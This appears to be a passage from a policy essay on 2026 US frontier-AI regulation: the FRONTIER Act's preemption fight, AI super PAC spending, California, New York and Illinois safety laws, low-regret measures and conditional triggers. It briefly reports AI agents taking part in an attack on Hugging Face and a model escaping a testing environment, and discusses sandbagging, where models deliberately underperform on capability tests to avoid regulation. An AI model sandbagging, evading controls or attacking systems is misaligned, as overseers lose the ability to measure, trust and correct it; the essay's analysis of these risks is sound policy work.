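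The FRONTIER Act's sponsors in Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, combined preemption of state laws with federal safety duties. Their first draft, published in early June 2026, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

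The sponsors took comments for seven weeks and narrowed the clause before introducing the Act in July, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the narrower clause would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. States could still protect minors, enforce their general laws and regulate companies that use AI.

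ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, objected that the Act would preempt state laws immediately, while the private assessors meant to check developers' safety work would take years to establish. The Act gives a new Commerce Department official 180 days just to write the rules for licensing the assessors. Until the assessors were in place, neither the states nor the federal government would have a working system of outside checks. ARI also objected that the preemption had no end date.

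On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. The federal law would set a minimum and override only weaker state laws. This would close most of the gap that ARI described, but companies would lose the single national rulebook that made the bill attractive to them. Courts might also have to decide which of two different laws is stricter.

| Period | Laws on frontier developers | Moves to override state laws |
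|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | |
| May–July 2025 | New York legislature passes the RAISE Act | House passes a ten-year moratorium; Senate removes it |
| September–December 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53; Hochul signs an agreed version of RAISE | Executive order against state laws |
| January–July 2026 | Utah bill fails; Illinois's SB 315 follows California's law | Three-year freeze in a House draft; narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act |
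| November 2026 | | Trahan proposes to let stricter state laws stand |

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law preempting state rules on AI. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in early September. Unless the bill passes before the new Congress convenes in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. At a debate on 1 December, which Keith covered, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

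### Money and votes in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker's figure of $79 million for AI super PAC spending. The totals in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* add up to about $117 million, partly because they rely on Public First's own accounts.

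The largest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. In his Democratic primary for Congress in June, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted the RAISE Act. But the race showed other politicians that writing such a law could make them a target.

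The industry then largely avoided close races. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, which she lost.

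Win rates are a poor guide to which side prevailed. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races and Public First's won 10 of 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had said little about AI. Some also did not adopt its agenda. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Wiener won a US House seat with Public First's help.

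Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They had clear majorities by the next morning, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026), which cited the Associated Press and The New York Times. Lau and colleagues report that a month later Democrats held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good.

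That is some evidence of a mandate, but AI was not the main reason for the result. Boston 25 News' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the result to high prices, the war with Iran and worries about corruption. Much of the anger over AI was about data centres and jobs, and a voter who wants to stop a data centre may have no opinion on safety audits.

The majorities also do not allow Democrats to legislate alone. They are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and Trump has promised to use his veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats are 11 senators and about 31 representatives short.

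### What SB 1047 caused

Leicht's mechanism suggests that SB 1047 came too early and provoked the preemption drive. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm fought the bill in 2024, and the two men gave Leading the Future $25 million each, so the opposition carried over as Leicht predicted. The group made Bores its main target because he wrote a law whose first version closely resembled SB 1047.

The link to preemption itself is weaker. Technology companies had asked Congress to override state privacy laws well before ChatGPT. In 2025, supporters of a moratorium mainly cited the number and variety of state bills. Schruers's trade group counted 1,134 AI bills introduced that year and 131 enacted. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) argues for a moratorium without mentioning SB 1047, and takes its main example from laws on the use of a person's likeness. The administration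 aimed most directly at Colorado's discrimination law. The Justice Department sued over it, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that treats laws like it as preempted where they conflict with federal rules.

On the opposite reading, SB 1047 did the softening up that Kingdon described. On the day of the veto, three of the bill's supporters, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, credited it with bringing AI safety to the forefront of a national movement (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Advocates who have just lost can be expected to say this, but later events give the claim better support. The veto led to the expert group, the group's report shaped SB 53, and SB 53 supplied much of the language for New York's final law.

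The FRONTIER Act also uses SB 53's terms, such as "frontier developer" and "critical safety incident", and defines a catastrophe in nearly the same way, as about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The 2026 incidents could not have prompted the California and New York laws, because both governors signed those laws before the incidents occurred.

More evidence would help distinguish the two readings. Donors' records and lobbyists' messages could show whether they sought preemption because of SB 1047 or would have done so anyway. Interviews with legislators who opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53 could show whether the first debate persuaded them or SB 53 simply required less. A comparison with similar states where nobody had attempted an early bill would be better still, but by 2025 legislators everywhere knew about California's attempt. So far, only public statements, the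 order of events and the wording of the laws are available.

This evidence better supports the second reading. How the veto led to SB 53 is well documented, though a disclosure law might have passed without the veto, since leading companies had promised to publish safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. SB 1047 probably strengthened the opposition, but it seems to have been one of several causes of the preemption drive, and a smaller one than Colorado's law and the number of state bills.

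The two effects can also support each other. Companies want one national rulebook because states have passed their own laws, so Congress can offer to preempt those laws in exchange for federal safety duties. Without SB 53 and its successors, supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have had less to offer companies.

### Leicht's argument after 2026

Leicht doubted that the early campaigns had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely, and at the federal level he has not been proved wrong. The opposition he predicted has organised, with far more money than it had in 2024, but he overestimated its power. California passed SB 53 less than ten months after his essay, the Senate rejected the moratorium, and Leading the Future became so unpopular that Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million.

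He was also right that AI would become a partisan issue, though the causes differ from those he stressed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that most of the industry's largest donors gave mainly to Republicans, and that Democrats campaigned against those donors. The White House's hostility to state laws probably did more to divide the parties than any alliance between safety groups and unions. The division is still incomplete, since Fiefia, Roy and Donalds are all Republicans.

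Leicht thought advocates should have used the first political window to focus on AI safety institutes, which met little resistance and could speak with authority when the next window opened. His advice looks weaker after the Trump administration renamed the American institute and the British one lost access to new models. However, he had recommended writing the institutes into law, which neither government had done.

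His case depends on danger growing gradually, with warnings before any catastrophe, and he admits that sudden jumps would weaken it. The events of 2026 roughly fit that condition, causing alarm but only limited damage, and they opened a second window. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act days after OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, but a draft had been ready for seven weeks. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited an escape from a developer's testing environment "just this week". In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposal were in place, but the political will was missing.

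Leicht advises advocates to choose their moment carefully. They can't control when an incident like the July attack happens, but they can choose how hard to push in the meantime. Drafting a bill, holding hearings on it and testing it in one state provoke less opposition than demanding binding limits nationwide, and they give legislators a text to use after the next incident. That preparation is less useful if preemption stops states from trying out new rules. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze for this reason, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

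## Measures with low regret if forecasts prove wrong

Legislators who disagree about when dangerous AI capabilities will arrive can still agree on low-regret measures, which impose little burden if the capabilities do not arrive and help a lot if they do. Advocates describe many different proposals as low-regret, so a legislature needs a way to check that claim.

### A test with four questions

A legislature can ask four questions about any measure:

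- What does it cost if the feared capabilities never arrive?
- What does it yield if they do?
- How long does it take to build?
- How easily can a later government undo it?

A cheap measure can still be a poor choice if it prevents little harm. With the numbers used earlier for the break-even rule, a measure that costs 1 and prevents a tenth of the harm needs a 40 percent chance of early arrival to justify it, the same as a measure that costs 10 and prevents all the harm.

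Reversibility is both a strength and a weakness, because a later government can drop a good measure as quickly as a mistaken one.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, give the fullest argument for this kind of measure. Under their strategy, which they call "radical optionality", governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate well if that becomes necessary. They make four assumptions:

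- AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The record of agencies and testing bodies supports the last assumption well. The first assumption requires only a real possibility, so people who expect slow progress can still accept it. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) relaxes the period to about 15 years.

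Winter and Bullock think governments should devote an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital to preparation. They argue that a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would justify a measure many times over, even if there is a 95 percent chance that it wastes its budget. The only downside they want governments to weigh carefully is harm to innovation.

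Even a small chance of helping can justify a generous budget. A measure with a 5 percent chance of helping breaks even if its benefit, when it does help, is 20 times its cost. To break even, an $84 million testing budget would need to produce about $1.7 billion in benefits if it helped, which is not much compared with the harms people fear from advanced AI. This does not justify unlimited budgets, because experts are scarce and doubling an agency's money may not double what it can do. A legislator who uses up political favours on one measure also has fewer left for the next.

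Some scholars use a similar argument to justify strict limits, saying that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reject this argument because AI's potential benefits may be as large as its risks: advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They can consistently favour spending on preparation over strict limits only because they expect preparation to barely reduce those benefits, and that expectation has to be checked for each measure.

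They apply the same reasoning to preemption. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a broad ban on state AI laws would probably stay in place without a federal law to follow it. They propose that Congress decide on a federal approach first and then override only the state laws that conflict with it.

They accept that most of the preparation in their strategy will turn out to be unnecessary if AI progress levels off, and that it will not be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. In the second case, governments may need substantive rules.

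### The Institute for Progress recommendations

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, assessed their argument in August and proposed 23 measures in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

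IFP found good evidence that companies were automating more of their research, but mixed evidence that this was speeding up progress. Anthropic's tests suggested an acceleration, while independent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI showed none as of August. METR's findings at Anthropic in November strengthened the case that progress is accelerating.

Because of this uncertainty, IFP recommends near-term policies that meet five criteria. They should:

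- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

These criteria cover cost and misuse in more detail than the four-question test does, but they leave out how long a measure takes to build and how easily a government can undo it.

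The 23 measures range from disclosure rules to research on verifying international agreements. The most concrete one would give CAISI, the US testing body, 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, up from about $10 million in 2026. IFP also wants CAISI to place staff inside AI companies and advise senior officials directly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 468* (2026) that the proposals would give governments more options.

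IFP treats pacing as a contingency plan. Officials and companies would agree in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky. If a company pursued one of them, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or wider use of existing models. IFP wants CAISI to write the guidelines now but does not ask anyone to commit to following them. Writing a plan takes little effort, and a government that has one is less likely to improvise in a crisis.

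Some of the 23 measures do less well on the test. IFP recommends tighter export controls on chips and the machines that make them, to extend the American lead. If the feared capabilities never arrive, American and allied suppliers will have lost foreign sales for little gain in safety. The report also recommends increasing the electricity supply and making data centres easier to build, which would be useful in most futures but might also bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

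### What the three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have already passed several of the measures recommended by IFP and by Winter and Bullock. All three laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. California and Illinois impose their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York amended its law in March 2026 to closely match California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

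| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the duties California places on large AI developers. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it judges and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it every year. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model before release and send the state a summary every three months of the risks from using its models internally. The attorney general can seek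 up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that New York adds an oversight office. In Illinois, auditors will send their full reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, and the public will get redacted summaries, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Illinois's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk will take effect in January 2027, a year before most of the state's other requirements.

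The compute threshold will cover more models over time. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in 2026. The revenue test should limit the heaviest duties to fewer companies, but it can miss a company that spends heavily and sells little. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the example of SSI, an AI company valued at $32 billion, and notes that the FRONTIER Act would add a test based on development spending.

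### The first year of SB 53

Issuing a framework is SB 53's most visible requirement, and IFP reports that several companies have done so to comply with state law. In May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a framework designed to match all three state laws.

A framework shows what a company has promised to do, but California has no regular way to check whether the company does it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned before the law took effect that the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concluded that the law gives the public a "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified compliance.

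In February 2026, California had not yet released its official incident reporting system and was giving companies contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. The law's 15-day deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, but the law does not define "discover".

The public still can't see how well the reporting works. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The state does not have to publish its first anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports until 2027, according to the software company ObjectSecurity.

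The most serious gap concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, which IFP says neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A lawyer could dispute IFP's reading, because SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. But a rule that depends on physical harm will exclude most near misses, the incidents a government most needs to learn from.

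In a Carnegie study published in November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and say California needs more capable organisations to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI systems that automate AI research. They also warn that early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports will shape the state's approach for years.

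*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, is also favourable. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. His support is notable because the institute also published Rinehart's argument for waiting.

The cost of complying is harder to establish. It is probably small for the largest developers, because many had promised to publish frameworks before any law required it. Winter and Bullock offer indirect evidence from the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule. The companies it would have covered did not object to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often.

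SB 53's first year suggests that a state can bring a disclosure law into force about three months after the governor signs it, and that companies will publish what it requires. Nobody outside the companies and the state government can yet tell whether the law has made any model safer.

### Running the test

Published frameworks are cheap and quick, but they prevent little by themselves. Incident reports could be more useful if the law covered near misses and models that a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. A separate federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover an internal model with a demonstrated ability to greatly speed up AI research.

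Whistleblower protection can help employees reveal what a company has chosen not to report. It has few drawbacks beyond some weak lawsuits by former employees and some risk to trade secrets. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks, and that late amendments reduced the number who qualify.

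Other employees must rely on California's general law, which protects people who report illegal activity. It may not protect someone who reports a danger that is legal. Winter and Bullock point out that releasing, without warning, a model as good at hacking as Mythos would probably have broken no law. They support a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect anyone who tells the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, whether or not it is illegal. American railway workers already have similar protection.

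Hiring and testing cost the most public money. IFP's figures for CAISI work out to about $457,000 per employee, though the budget would cover more than salaries. In return, the government would gain experts who could help with many AI risks even if automated research never became dangerous. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency.

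Securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, preserves a government's other options, because no later rule can recall weights that a thief has copied. Winter and Bullock propose voluntary federal security standards, which agencies could make a condition of grants and contracts. IFP wants the government to test shared guidelines in its own facility. Good security would protect trade secrets even if no dangerous capability appeared. Full protection against a foreign intelligence service would cost far more and could slow research, so a law requiring it is harder to call low-regret.

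An audit can check whether a company follows its own framework, or whether the framework is good enough. Illinois requires the first, simpler check. According to FAI, a US think tank, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have an auditor certify that they follow their frameworks, and very large ones to have a licensed organisation judge whether their safety practices are adequate. ARI (2026) also wants the federal government to set minimum standards for frameworks, because a company can fully comply with a weak one.

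| Measure | Cost if capabilities do not arrive | Yield if they do | Time to build | Ease of undoing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | Small, since many companies already write them | Modest, since outsiders can only compare promises | About 3 months in California | Easy | Low regret |
| Incident reports | Small | High if they cover near misses and internal models | Months, plus time to train staff to use them | Easy | Low regret |
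| Whistleblower protection | Some weak lawsuits and risk to trade secrets | High if a company hides a danger | None once the law is in force | Easy | Low regret |
| Government hiring and testing | About $84 million a year in IFP's plan | High, since officials need experts to judge other evidence | About 13 months to a first test in Britain | Easy to cut, slow to rebuild | Low regret |
| Security of model weights | Small for guidelines, large for defence against foreign spies | High, since nobody can recall a stolen model | Probably months for guidelines, years for full protection | Easy for guidelines, but spending on facilities is sunk | Low regret for guidelines only |
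| Independent audits | Moderate, for fees and staff time | Modest for compliance, higher for adequacy | About 18 months in Illinois | Harder once auditors depend on the work | Low regret for compliance, borderline for adequacy |

The measures also depend on one another. An incident report is of little use to an office where nobody can understand it, and a testing team learns less if developers share no information with it. A government that wants only one should probably start with hiring, because it takes longer than passing a disclosure rule and makes the other measures more useful.

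### Too small for the danger

Leicht supports measures like these but doubts that they can be expanded enough to match the problem. They work for almost any kind of AI because they depend little on how the technology behaves. A rule strong enough to prevent a major harm would have to be based on that behavior.

He also thinks these measures are politically weak, writing that "'We should at least…' is, paradoxically, often not a very powerful slogan." Advocates who tell a politician that AI may be the riskiest technology in history, then ask for a reporting requirement, give that politician little to campaign on.

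He is right about the limits of these measures. A published framework would not have stopped OpenAI's agents. Winter and Bullock answer that people who want stricter rules should support these measures anyway while they campaign for more. That is reasonable as long as nobody presents them as sufficient protection.

Small measures have done better politically than Leicht expected. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously. CSIS sees signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws.

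However, Leicht was concerned with finding politicians to lead a campaign for larger measures, and easy votes for small bills do not show that such politicians exist. Illinois is better evidence against him, because it passed an audit requirement about nine months after California left one out. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has also predicted that audits could return in California under its next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

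### Convenient for industry

Large developers may support disclosure laws because they expect such laws to delay real limits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and presents the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reports that lobbying also weakened SB 53, which lost safety and liability provisions before it passed.

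Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* argues on behalf of start-ups that the shared template may suit the largest developers but still affects start-ups that build products on those developers' models.

A measure can be useful even if industry supports it. Companies may accept incident reporting because it places little burden on them, which is also a reason for the public to want it. Winter and Bullock say openly that they want to postpone limits, but they also want governments to prepare in case limits are needed.

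The objection is stronger when a disclosure law is part of a package. Suppose Congress requires safety frameworks and, in return, prevents states from regulating frontier developers in any other way. The frameworks would still be cheap and easy to undo, but the ban on state rules could last for decades. Legislators should therefore apply the four questions to the whole package, including anything it would prevent them from doing later.

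### Capture and misuse

A government that builds the capacity to regulate may be more inclined to use it. Bullock acknowledges this risk and admits that he cannot promise officials will never abuse that capacity. He and Winter rely mainly on oversight by elected politicians to prevent abuse. They also leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals, because a government could use them against its critics. In their view, the US Department of War appeared to do something similar when it used powers meant for foreign adversaries and emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract dispute.

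Giving a testing body the power to block AI models is risky because the president may be able to control how it uses that power. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, so an agency that Congress intended to be independent may have to follow the president's wishes. Letting the body only test models and publish the results is less risky.

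Keeping an agency weak also doesn't prevent heavy-handed government. The Commerce Department used existing export-control powers against Anthropic in June 2026, while CAISI was still small. With more experts, officials might have reached the same decision, but they could have explained it better or chosen a narrower one.

Capture by industry is a more likely problem than sudden abuse. Few people understand frontier AI well, and they often move between government, research and companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write the Carnegie study of SB 53, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the study, has joined OpenAI, and another co-writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly.

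IFP's plan could add to this problem. Staff whom CAISI places inside companies would learn a great deal, but they might come to share the companies' views. CAISI would sign contracts with the same companies to support safety research, which could make it reluctant to criticise them. Rotating the staff and publishing test results would reduce these risks at little cost.

### Where low regret ends

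A measure is no longer low-regret if it requires developers to get permission before they act. If the danger proves imaginary, a reporting rule will have wasted some staff time, but a licensing system will have delayed every useful model that had to wait for approval. Licensing is also slow to set up, because officials need standards and experts before they can judge an application. It can be hard to repeal too, since licensed companies may want to keep out unlicensed competitors.

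The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, shows how close testing can come to licensing. Winter and Bullock list it among efforts to set up federal testing. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a libertarian critique, objects that developers would have to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before deploying them. It also says the department could nationalise a technology it considered too dangerous. A testing programme could be low-regret without these powers, but they could discourage investment even if no dangerous model ever appeared.

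Adequacy audits are a borderline case. A developer remains free to release its model if the auditor can only publish a critical report. But if the law forbids release until the auditor approves, that approval is a licence, even though a private organisation grants it.

Limits on training are the clearest example of a measure that would be harmful if forecasts proved wrong. A cap on computing power would delay medical and scientific uses along with dangerous ones, and developers in countries without a cap could continue. A cap might be easier to repeal than a licensing system, because the largest developers would probably want it gone, but repeal would not undo the delay.

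A high-regret measure can still be the right choice. The FDA's power to keep drugs off the market protected many American children from thalidomide, although American nuclear licensing shows how long a flawed permission system can last. A legislature that expects a catastrophic capability within two years may reasonably accept the drawbacks of a licence or a training limit. But it has to defend that choice with a forecast, and cannot tell people who expect slow progress that the measure would do little harm if they are right.

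## Rules that can be changed or switched on later

A legislature can adopt a licence or a training limit early with less risk if the rule stays dormant until the danger is closer, or if it is easy to correct. There are four main devices for doing this. They differ mostly in what happens if nobody acts, which matters because legislatures often don't. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) makes the same point about laws with an end date, which formally differ from permanent laws only in what happens by default.

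| Device | What it does | If nobody acts | Who must act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule | Becomes law now, but its duties begin only once a stated condition holds | Duties never begin | Whoever certifies the condition | The trigger is vague, or someone games or blocks it |
| Sunset clause | Ends a law on a set date | The law ends | The legislature, to renew it | Legislators renew it without thought, or a good law lapses |
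| Compulsory review | Makes a named body re-examine a law on a schedule | The law continues unchanged | The reviewer, then the legislature or agency | Nobody acts on the report |
| Delegated definition | Lets an agency change part of what a law covers | The old definition stays | The agency | The agency is slow, or cannot change the part that matters |

### A conditional rule in full

Congress used conditional rules in nineteenth-century trade embargoes, and in 1813 the Supreme Court upheld a law that the president could revive by proclamation. Ranchordás, in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, calls such rules "sunrise clauses" and recommends them for technologies that are not yet mature.

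Suppose a legislature fears AI systems that can break into a well-defended company network unaided, a job that would take a skilled human 40 hours. It could pass a rule with these terms:

- **Trigger:** A model from any developer breaks into simulated networks that would take a skilled human 10 hours, without help, in at least 50 of 100 attempts.
- **Measurement:** The government's testing body runs the attempts on networks that it keeps secret and replaces regularly. Developers that spend more than a set amount on research must give it access to their models with the safeguards switched off. It has 30 days to confirm a result and publish its reasons.
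- **Duty:** Every developer above that spending level must check the identity and purpose of customers who use its most capable models for security work.
- **Notice:** The duty begins 60 days after the testing body publishes its finding.
- **Appeal:** A developer has 15 days to challenge the measurement in court, and the court has 30 days to rule, so it decides before the duty begins.

The trigger has to come before the capability the legislature fears, or the duty will always start late. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every D months, a trigger at t hours gives a warning of

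D × log₂(T/t)

months before AI can complete tasks of T hours. With a doubling time of four months, a trigger at 10 hours gives eight months' warning of the 40-hour attack. Confirmation and notice use up three of them. If progress became twice as fast, the warning would fall to four months, which is still enough. A trigger at 20 hours would then give only two months, and the duty would begin a month late.

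The number of attempts matters because a model can pass by luck. A model that succeeds 40 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance of at least 5 successes in 10 attempts, but only about a 3 percent chance of at least 50 in 100.

The lead time is only three months, whereas a new technical safety rule may need four or five years. The legislature shortens it by completing the slow stages in advance, including building the testing body. The rule also requires the government to publish its reasons, which the Commerce Department did not do when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

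The legislature could add a conditional sunset clause, which might end the duty once ordinary security software reliably stops the same models on the same networks. Gangur (2025) notes in *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* that such clauses are more complex and less debated than those tied to a date.

### Leicht's objections

Leicht writes that conditional policy "looks elegant on a whiteboard, but does extremely poorly in practice". He thinks legislators face a bad choice between vague and precise triggers. If the trigger is vague, such as the judgement of an expert panel, companies cannot tell when the law will apply to them. If it is a precise test score, a developer can train its model to score differently. The worst case is "sandbagging", in which a capable model deliberately scores low to stay outside the rule.

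A precise trigger is still the better choice, partly for legal reasons. Ranchordás finds that conditions which leave little room for discretion seem unproblematic, while those that need an official's judgement raise questions about how much power a legislature may delegate. The legislature has to make the trigger hard to game.

In the example, one model from any developer triggers the duty for every developer. A developer therefore gains nothing by hiding its model's ability unless its rivals hide theirs too. The drawback is that developers with weaker models must also check their customers.

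This doesn't help if the models themselves underperform whenever they recognise a test. The testing body could compare each model's scores with its performance in ordinary work, and examine further any model that finds serious flaws for paying customers but fails on the test networks. The law could also add a second trigger, such as a confirmed break-in to a real system by a model that nobody told to attack it. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have met that condition, regardless of the agents' test scores.

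Suppose a duty starts when either tests or incident reports flag a model as dangerous. If tests miss a dangerous model 40 percent of the time and incident reports independently miss it half the time, the chance that both miss it is 20 percent. Using two triggers also produces more false alarms. If each independently goes off wrongly 5 percent of the time, at least one will do so almost 10 percent of the time.

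A legislature can also reward good results. Ranchordás gives the example of a law that would allow driverless taxis on the roads once they pass safety tests, which gives the manufacturer a strong reason to do well on them. An AI law could similarly release a developer from the duty if its safeguards withstand expert attack. The developer would then have no reason to underperform deliberately, but a model that behaves well only during tests could still pass.

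Whoever certifies the condition can also refuse to, and a president could pressure a testing body to refuse. One remedy is to treat the condition as met if the body doesn't rule on a reported result within its 30-day limit.

Leicht's political objection is harder to answer. Lawmakers want to show voters that they have dealt with a worry, and a law that has no effect until later gives them little to show. He thinks conditional rules suit subjects that few voters follow, and AI is no longer one of them.

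The best reply is that the testing body and the right of access in the example would take effect immediately, and a politician could campaign on those. A conditional rule is also easier for sceptics to support, because someone who expects the capability in 2050 can vote for a duty they don't expect to bind anyone for decades.

Europe's experience supports Leicht, however, since lawmakers there rejected a conditional start for the AI Act's high-risk duties and chose fixed dates. A conditional rule probably has a better chance of passing as a clause in a larger bill than as its own bill.

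### Sunset clauses and reviews

Gersen's case for temporary laws is strongest for newly recognised risks. A legislature acting soon after a shock knows little and may overreact. An end date makes it return to the question when it knows more and the fear has faded. He also finds that American legislatures have often used temporary laws since colonial times, on subjects including bankruptcy and riots.

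Congress has renewed some temporary laws and let others expire. In March 2006, after an intense debate, it renewed most of the temporary provisions of the Patriot Act, its response to the September 11 attacks. It let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. It renewed the law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, several times before letting it expire. Gersen chose his examples to show how widely legislatures use temporary laws, so they can't be used to estimate how often such laws are renewed. They do show that an end date can force a real decision when the public cares about the subject.

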